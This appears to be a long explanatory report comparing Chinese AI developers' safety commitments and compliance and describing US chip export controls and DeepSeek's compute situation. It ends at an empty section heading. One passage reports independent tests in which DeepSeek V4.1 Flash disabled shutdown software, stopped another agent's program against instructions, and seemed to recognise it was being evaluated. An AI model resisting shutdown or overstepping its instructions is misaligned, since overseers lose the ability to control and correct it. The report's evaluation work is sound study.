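# Chinese AI companies on safety commitments and US chip export controls

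## What did Chinese AI companies promise on safety, and what do US chip controls restrict?

Most of China's leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers have signed voluntary commitments on the safety of their models. These are not legally binding, and their terms are close to those that American and European developers accepted in 2024. Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China by law, on national security grounds, and Chinese companies had no part in writing those controls. Both the commitments and the controls came at least partly from abroad, which raises the question of whether Chinese companies see them as a single policy for holding China back or as separate matters.

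Four companies have addressed the chip controls through their leaders or in official statements. DeepSeek, a start-up led by Liang Wenfeng, became known worldwide in January 2025 for a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Baidu, led by its co-founder Robin Li, runs China's best-known search engine and develops the Ernie models. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former executive at Google and Microsoft, founded 01.AI, which the regulatory news service MLex (2025) described as a specialist in open-source language models. Tencent, Xiaomi and Alibaba companies back Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models.

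### The chip controls

Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once. The combined processing power of those chips, or compute, limits how large a model they can build and how many users they can serve. The American company Nvidia is the leading supplier. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the chip controls, which require sellers to get a licence to export advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. BIS applies a presumption of denial to the most powerful chips, meaning it normally rejects applications to export them.

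The same department keeps the Entity List, which names organisations rather than products. Nobody may export controlled US goods or technology to a listed organisation without a licence. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. Being off the list does not give a Chinese company access to the best chips, because BIS controls exports of those chips to all of China.

The US government gives a military reason for the controls and a competitive one. BIS wrote in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) that it had imposed the controls because foreign adversaries want advanced chips and supercomputers to build AI models that strengthen their armed forces. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS gave the competitive reason, citing a need to maintain American technological superiority and the security benefits of leading in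 AI. A Chinese executive's complaint that Washington wants to keep China behind would therefore be close to the official wording. Neither reason concerns whether Chinese developers test their models properly, and better safety practice would not by itself earn a company a licence.

BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered both advanced chips and the means of making them, so that China could not simply replace imports with its own production. The additional rule of October 2023 closed technical gaps and targeted legal workarounds and smuggling, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary critical of the controls from the think tank Brookings.

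Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, and earned $12 billion to $15 billion from it in China in 2024. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked the chip, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The department reversed its decision in July. According to Brookings, however, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

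Something similar happened with the H200, a more capable Nvidia chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its export to China, and in January 2026 BIS moved chips of that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS attached conditions, including that a chip's shipments to China and Macau not exceed half its shipments to US customers and that an independent American laboratory check the chips before export. Yet by mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had bought no H200s, because the Chinese government would not let them. Brookings attributed this partly to a wish to build up Chinese chipmakers and partly to distrust of a supplier whose government kept changing the rules.

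China eased its import restrictions slightly in the summer, and the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese licences granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Both US and Chinese policy therefore contributed to the shortage of American chips in China for much of 2025 and 2026, so statements by Chinese executives that blame only Washington for a shortage in those years are incomplete.

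### The rule of November 2026

The controls applied to shipments of chips, so Chinese companies could also get compute by renting it. Brookings cites reports that ByteDance and Alibaba leased time on Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against this practice. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

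The fullest account of the rule is Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone in the world who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies to other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS measures compute in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations, and sets the threshold at 12 million TPP in one data centre or across several linked ones. Its January ceiling for H200-class chips was 21,000 TPP each, so about 570 chips at that ceiling would reach the threshold, far fewer than the 100,000 that ByteDance and Tencent could each license. A start-up can still rent a small cluster without triggering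 the licence requirement, but not enough compute for a large training run.

The rule also extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. Customers with American parent companies are exempt, subject to reporting. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025.

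The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, so the details could still change. Morrison Foerster also describes some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements as contestable, so it is not settled whether the companies that rented abroad were breaking any rule.

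The Chinese government objected at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the US of economic coercion and unjustified suppression of China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they exchanged warm words but reached no settlement on chips.

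As of the start of December 2026, the most advanced American AI chips remain barred from China, Nvidia has stopped shipping the older chips it may sell there under licence, and renting chips abroad on a large scale also requires a licence. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, as Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. American AI companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs. The technology news site The Information described the combined pressure in *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

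### The Seoul commitments

The safety commitments arose separately, from a series of international summits on AI. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, at the second summit on 21 May 2024. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The full text is in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

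The central promise is to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will measure severe risks from its models and what it will do if they are too high. Signatories were to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs set out what the companies undertake:

- They assess risks across a model's whole life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training (paragraph I).
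- They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they can reduce it, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples (II).
- They describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model (III).
- They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (IV).
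- They keep investing in their ability to do all this, and assign staff and resources to it (V and VI).
- They publish how they are carrying out the commitments, apart from sensitive details, and explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play in checking them (VII and VIII).

Paragraph IV is the most demanding, because a company that keeps to it must be ready to abandon a model it has paid to develop. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the promise is only as strict as they are. The text also says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out the vaguest ones.

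Signatories also agree to a list of current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it can fail or cause harm. Several provisions give a role to a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should consider that government's views when setting thresholds, where appropriate, and give it or other trusted parties the details they cannot publish. A Chinese signatory's home government is Beijing. Signing gives neither London nor Washington any power over a Chinese company, which is evidence against seeing the Seoul commitments as an instrument of Western control.

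Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. Nine of the other 15 were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The rest were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. On 7 February 2025 the British government added four more names. Two were Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, which develops language models and character-based chatbots. The other two were Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic AI, MLex reported.

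Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported that the summit's organisers approached Chinese companies beforehand, having realised that the commitments would carry limited weight without them. He wrote that the low Chinese turnout was "not necessarily due to lack of interest", but did not name the companies approached or give a firm reason why they held back.

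He did suggest a pattern that may help explain it. He argued that governance ideas gain lasting legitimacy in China when people can trace them to Chinese roots, so the country often starts a domestic project shortly before joining an international one. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI summit, in November 2023. If companies follow the same pattern, they would sign a Chinese text first and the international one later. 01.AI and MiniMax did roughly that, but two companies are weak evidence for a general pattern.

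### The AIIA commitments

The Chinese text followed in December 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) led the effort under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and a ministry think tank announced the commitments. According to Singer, the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for binding Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. An AIIA pledge may therefore be an early version of future regulation, which gives companies a reason to sign it that they lack for the Seoul text.

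An English version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), lists the first 17 signatories under their registered names, some translated literally. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Beijing Zero One Everything" is 01.AI, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and "Beijing Volcano Engine" is ByteDance's cloud unit. The others are Alibaba, Baidu, Megvii, Zhipu, 4Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant Group, 360, SenseTime, Tencent, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and China Mobile. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, is on neither this list nor the Seoul one.

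The text consists of six commitments, most of which have a partial counterpart in the Seoul document.

In Commitment I, companies promise to name a leader responsible for safety, set up specialised teams and manage risk throughout a model's development and use. Seoul signatories promise much the same in paragraphs I and VI. The AIIA text also includes appropriate safety measures for open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not mention. This matters in China because many leading developers there publish open weights that anyone can download and run. Commitment I also contains the nearest equivalent to the Seoul thresholds, a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". A company need not publish its baselines, justify them or illustrate them with examples, and the text does not specify what happens when a model falls short of one.

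Under Commitment II, companies will have red-teaming experts test their models before each release or update. Singer treats this as equivalent to the Seoul promise and describes both as a search for severe threats. That is a generous reading of the Chinese text, at least in its English version. The evaluations it mentions for large models mostly test whether a model works reliably. They cover understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. Seoul signatories promise to test for "severe and novel threats" and to use outside testers as well as their own.

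Commitments III and IV cover security in more detail than the Seoul text does. Companies promise to protect training data against poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples to distort what a model learns. They also promise to encrypt operational data and limit access to it, run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure, and prepare procedures for responding to incidents. The Seoul text has no provision on training data. Its security promises focus on preventing outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing model weights, which is less of a concern for a company that releases its weights publicly.

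The two documents are most similar on transparency. In Commitment V, companies agree to disclose their safety measures and inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and risks, for instance through model documentation or service agreements. Seoul signatories promise the same, but must also publish their safety framework and explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks.

In Commitment VI, companies pledge to research the risks of new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, to share their findings, and to use AI to address society's most pressing problems. The Seoul list of best practices ends with nearly the same items, research on societal risks and help with the world's greatest challenges. Singer concluded from such parallels that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

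If so, the drafters left out the strictest part of their model. The AIIA text contains no threshold of intolerable risk and no promise to halt a model's development or release, whatever testers find. Singer suggests an economic reason. He infers that the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that fixed red lines could have looked too restrictive. The alliance has not given this explanation itself.

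All four companies signed the Chinese text, but only two signed the international one, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The government last updated its list of signatories on 7 February 2025.

| Company | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes (December 2024) |
| Baidu | No | Yes (December 2024) |
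| 01.AI | Yes (February 2025) | Yes (December 2024) |
| Zhipu | Yes (May 2024) | Yes (December 2024) |

DeepSeek and Baidu could thus release a model that their own testers consider dangerous without violating the wording of either text. Zhipu and 01.AI would break their commitments by doing so, and both must also publish a safety framework. Zhipu had almost nine months to write one before the Paris summit, while 01.AI joined the list three days before the summit opened.

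## Have the companies done what they promised?

At the end of 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised, and Zhipu still had none in June 2026. Compliance with the AIIA commitments appears better, but only by the companies' own accounts. In July 2025, 18 companies reported what they were doing to carry out those commitments.

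### Safety frameworks

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the eleven American companies have published one, as have three of the six from Canada, France, South Korea and Abu Dhabi, but none of the three from China (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) has. Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute haven't either. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI on its own devices, but METR counts neither among the 12.

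Elmgren, Singer and Guest also concluded in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. They described compliance as patchy worldwide.

One source disagreed about Zhipu. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recorded that Zhipu had published a framework and was putting it into practice. But METR's December 2025 count did not include one, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, states that Zhipu has no published framework and recommends that it write one. The November entry was probably a mistake, or gave Zhipu credit for something less than a full framework. The institute did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI, so the evidence that those two have no framework is older.

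The 12 published frameworks vary a good deal in strength. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine state when the company would hold back a model's release, and eight state when it would stop developing one. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting release or development, and it deals mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. A company could therefore meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a framework without the strictest promises.

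Some of the companies with the most detailed frameworks have since weakened them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Zhipu and 01.AI are still further behind, because outsiders can read the American frameworks and see when they change. American developers also have a growing legal reason to publish, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

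### What companies reported to AIIA

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, is AIIA's secretariat and drafted its commitments. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, gives the number of signatories as 22, up from the original 17. It says that 18 companies disclosed their safety practices in July 2025, seven months after the first signings. The disclosures contain 43 items under the six commitments, including how companies organise their safety teams, what risk baselines they set, and how they red-team models and respond to emergencies.

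This is more than the Chinese signatories have done under the Seoul commitments, and AIIA set up a public website for the answers. But CAICT's report attributes none of the 43 items to DeepSeek, Baidu or Zhipu, and it does not assess whether any company's baseline is strict enough. As of January 2026, the scheme's organiser still regarded verification as a task for later. The report proposes that the industry use testing, controlled trials and outside partners to make sure that companies' disclosures are true and that the measures they describe work in practice. CAICT also thanks Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent for their guidance and help with the report, so it is not an independent audit of those companies.

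The report's examples give some idea of what Chinese companies mean by risk management. Alibaba's requirements cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. To show how a developer decides which severe risks are acceptable, CAICT uses OpenAI's framework, which has categories for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and gives no equivalent from a Chinese company.

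### The dispute over the July 2025 text

In the same month as the disclosures, CAICT and several partner institutions from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented a new version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA is a network of universities, laboratories and institutes that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. Elmgren and colleagues called the new text a second round of commitments and wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from it. If DeepSeek had signed in December 2024 and refused seven months later, that would suggest it was backing away from its promises.

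In a comment, a reader called the article highly misleading. The reader said the text was a plan for future work, so naturally no company had signed it yet, and added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) contains seven commitments, most of them nearly identical to the AIIA ones, and its preamble calls them a code of conduct. CnAISDA's members launch the framework in their own name, and it lists no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that the company refused to sign. CAICT's announcement says that CAICT will work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice through disclosures and testing.

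The new version makes only small changes. It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation and public education, and the sixth now includes assessing how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. The sixth no longer includes the China AI Industry Alliance's phrase about "uncontrollable elements", so it focuses more on misuse and less on loss of control. The sixth commitment still sets no threshold at which a company must stop.

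### Testing for severe risks

The AIIA commitments do not require companies to publish their red-teaming results, and few results are public. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Baidu and Zhipu, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of those 31, the result was available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

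These numbers are better evidence of how open companies are than of how much they test, since companies may test in private. They also cover several years before the commitments existed, and probably include many minor variants that no developer would test separately. But SemiAnalysis counted safety evaluations of any kind, so the number of models with published tests for severe risks can't be higher than its count.

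The Future of Life Institute looked at severe risks more directly. In its risk assessment category, it grades developers on whether they test their main models for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or copying themselves without human help, and whether outsiders check the results. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received an F, as did Mistral. The institute wrote that these companies offered little or nothing to assess. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews at the 2026 World AI Conference, similarly found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities.

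Outsiders have tested some of the models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released with open weights in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, and its cyberattack capabilities to those of an Anthropic model from February 2026. CAISI called its safeguards and security "mixed". Zhipu had promised a safety framework by February 2025 whatever its next model could do, so the promise applied even if GLM-5.2 was too far behind the leaders to count as a frontier model under the Seoul definition. Zhipu could argue that it was too far behind, though its lag in cyber capabilities was only about four months.

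In a similar test, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with core members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The evaluations tested whether the model, working as an agent, would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people. When warned that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade it to interfere.

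Fangcun found the model safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several respects, including scenarios that involved blackmail. It also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no funding or special access, so the tests are independent, but they are not evidence of what DeepSeek itself checked before release. CAICT had discussed models that resist shutdown in its January report, and named only examples from OpenAI and Anthropic.

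### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of these companies. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One was Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. The experts used public documents and a survey, which Zhipu answered and DeepSeek did not. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

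| Area | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Mistral | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | F | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D- | B+ |
| Overall grade | D- | F | F | C+ |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.66 |

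Zhipu and DeepSeek both received a D in the winter 2025 edition, so their grades have fallen. Anthropic scored highest of the nine companies and Mistral lowest. Elon Musk's xAI also failed, with 0.65, even though it has published a framework. Poor safety practice is therefore not limited to China, although no Chinese company scored close to the top three, all American-owned. The index does not cover Baidu or 01.AI.

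The grades reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or just says little about them, and that it cannot verify what companies report. This probably hurts DeepSeek most, since it did not answer the survey. The institute tried to limit bias by giving its experts an explanation of Chinese regulation. The experts credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers and having a dedicated safety team, which slightly raised its grade for frameworks. One expert called the safety commitments signed by companies without a framework "generic and used only as a reference".

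Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has publicly backed stricter limits on AI than his company has committed to in writing. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) checked eight leading developers and found that no other company leader had signed. Nobody from DeepSeek signed the statement.

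### Mandatory registration

Chinese companies also have legal duties separate from both sets of commitments. Before they open a generative AI service to the public, they must complete a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. They must also label what it generates. Companies had registered 538 services by the end of August 2025, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), a Chinese report on the use of generative AI.

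A registered service has passed a government check, which voluntary commitments don't guarantee, but the check is mainly about content. Graylin and colleagues report that regulators focus on whether a model's output follows state rules and avoids politically sensitive topics, and pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse or systems that escape human control. A company can therefore meet its legal duties without testing for the risks that the Seoul commitments address. The Future of Life Institute's experts made a related criticism of Zhipu and DeepSeek, whose ratings they attributed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own initiative.

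The authorities enforce these rules. The internet regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and unlabelled output. In an account reproduced by the law firm Merits & Tree, the regulator also reported that, in response, Zhipu built a model to screen text, images and other media, DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies in its training data, and MiniMax blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. Of these measures, MiniMax's comes closest to addressing the severe misuse covered by the Seoul commitments.

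Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, has the expertise to run a stricter check. In July 2025, with the safety consultancy Concordia AI, it published its own framework for managing severe risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to models from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu before their release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve those models.

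## How does Liang Wenfeng say chip controls affect DeepSeek?

Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek has too few advanced chips, and in a July 2024 interview he publicly blamed export bans. In leaked minutes of a May 2026 investor meeting, he attributes the whole gap between Chinese and American AI to compute. Neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when the press reported them, so the 2024 interview is firmer evidence of his views, though it is older.

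### The 2024 interview

In a rare interview, Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business news site 36Kr, asked Liang whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded all of DeepSeek's work at the time. He replied that it had no such plans in the short term, because money had never been the problem: "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The quotation is from the English translation in *Deepseek*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

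Liang also estimated that Chinese developers might need four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought their model designs and training methods might be half as efficient, which would double the compute needed. They might also learn half as much from their data, so they would have to process twice as much of it, doubling the compute again. He offered no measurements, so this is an informed guess.

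The fourfold figure describes a gap in technique, which makes a chip shortage hurt more but which a company can narrow through research, without importing anything. Liang said DeepSeek was trying to narrow it. Its V2 model used a new form of attention, the mechanism that a language model uses to relate each word to the words before it. Waves reported that the new form cut memory use to 5–13% of the standard design's.

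In the same interview, Liang named causes unrelated to US policy. He said that Chinese companies were used to following others, and that the real gap was between originality and imitation. In his view, they had enough capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to innovate.

### How the minutes surfaced

On the evening of 22 July 2026, a document of more than 30,000 Chinese characters began to circulate in the industry, according to *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from it published by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the news portal ifeng. The document purports to record a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors. Momentum Works, which publishes research on Asia's digital economy, translated part of it and warned that it came from an unofficial recording. The text appears to be the output of speech-to-text software, which can easily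 garble numbers and technical terms.

Bloomberg, in a report in Fortune (2026), said it had not verified the document either and that DeepSeek did not immediately answer its questions. Some indirect evidence supports the document, though. Two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of commercialisation, which is also a theme of the minutes. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek later suspended a second funding round, partly because the online reports of his comments had frustrated Liang. This evidence makes it likely that the meeting took place and that the document resembles what he said there, but it does not confirm any single figure.

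Liang was also trying to raise money from his audience, which gave him reason to stress both how little compute he had and how well he used it.

### Twenty thousand chips

In the minutes, Liang says that differences in compute account for all the differences between China and the US in talent, models and applications, as Zhang reported for the news service Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He attributes China's shortage of compute to restrictions on buying advanced chips and to lower capital investment in AI.

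Only the first of these is US policy, and the second is a change from 2024, when Liang said money was no problem. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. He told the investors that even if DeepSeek spent all the new money on compute, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest existing ones. He estimated that those have about 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses at each step, while the leading Chinese models have tens of billions. He said training one that large would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting chips for research. If he is right, lifting the controls alone would not close the gap.

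Liang said DeepSeek's own stock was equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He did not say which chips they were. Chinese companies had bought no H200s under the new US licensing policy by mid-May, so these were either other chips that he counted as H-series equivalents or chips that DeepSeek obtained some other way.

He also said DeepSeek had got its results with a twentieth of American compute. Together, the two figures imply an American stock of 20 × 20,000 = 400,000 H-series equivalents. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that he was comparing DeepSeek with one leading American company rather than the whole country, that he meant total stocks rather than the chips used for a particular model, and that the twentieth refers to DeepSeek's stock in May. If most of the chips had only just arrived, DeepSeek built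 its earlier models with fewer than 10,000, and the same ratio would give an American figure below 200,000.

Liang's figure of 20,000 is unconfirmed, and an outside estimate casts some doubt on it. In its introduction to the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk cited a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including High-Flyer's clusters. Some of the difference may come from how the chips are counted, since 50,000 weaker chips such as the H20 could amount to far fewer equivalents.

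Liang's estimates of how far DeepSeek trails the US vary even more. In a few sentences quoted by 凤凰网科技, he says 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and, "simply put", two years. Zhang reported 12 to 18 months. Liang doesn't define the lag, for instance as the time a Chinese model takes to match a given American one on a given test, so his estimates are hard to check. CAISI's results imply a lag of about six months for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which fits Liang's lowest estimate, though for a different company.

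His claim that everything comes down to compute also conflicts with an answer he gave at the same meeting. An investor asked about post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its initial training. According to Momentum Works' translation, Liang said the gap there was mainly in high-quality data labelled by people. He said American companies had started earlier and DeepSeek needed time to catch up, which neither money nor chips would shorten. He expected Chinese developers to largely solve the problem within a year.

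### Huawei and "noncompliant" chips

*The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's analysis of the minutes, says Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

The obvious reading of "noncompliant" in the transcript is that DeepSeek gets American chips in breach of US export controls, which would mean the controls restrict it less than they appear to on paper. But Beijing was also discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips at the time, so Liang could have been referring to Chinese rules. One word isn't enough to tell which he meant, and the transcript is unconfirmed, so he may not have said it.

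Liang says DeepSeek buys from Huawei to help it build a domestic ecosystem, meaning the software, tools and experienced engineers that make a chip usable. In 2024 he said Chinese chips struggled because they lacked a supporting technical community. By 2026 he expected the industry to see within a year that the ecosystem was no longer a problem. He argued that AI can now write much of the code that once tied developers to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. DeepSeek also uses TileLang, a programming language in which its engineers can quickly rewrite Nvidia's software.

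Liang told investors that the 950 SuperPod, a large cluster of Huawei chips, could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at a somewhat higher price. That seems generous given his own figures, which show that it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip and that the Huawei chips arrive two years later. He would write off an Nvidia chip over five years but a Huawei chip over three at most, because after that the Huawei chip would use too much electricity for the work it does.

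According to the minutes, the main constraint is how many chips Huawei can make. At a ratio of four to one, a model as large as the biggest American ones would need 200,000 Ascend 950s, and DeepSeek's allocation is 8% of that. Liang also told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei's training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The investors at the May meeting seem to have had doubts. ChinaTalk noted that training on domestic chips drew more questions than any other topic and that Liang offered few specifics.

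### Do the controls hold DeepSeek back or make it more efficient?

Supporters of the controls can quote Liang on how much smaller his models are and how few chips he has, while critics can quote him on efficiency. He told investors that DeepSeek might have a lasting cost advantage over American companies, which never learn to be as efficient because "they don't have to do it."

These two positions are compatible, because a shortage of chips can lead a company to get more from each one and still leave it unable to build what a rival with twenty times as many can. Liang clearly doesn't regard the shortage as a benefit on balance. He said he would buy as many chips as he could get at a reasonable price, ideally spending the new money within six months. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can copy them and apply them to far more hardware. Efficiency may therefore help DeepSeek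 keep up, but it is unlikely to put it ahead for long.

Liang attributes DeepSeek's efficiency only partly to scarcity. In the minutes, he says that a purely commercial company has little incentive to make its models cheaper to run, but his staff want ordinary people to be able to afford them. He says employees cheered in the company chat when DeepSeek cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been. DeepSeek might have pursued efficiency without the controls, though perhaps less urgently.

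### The distillation charge

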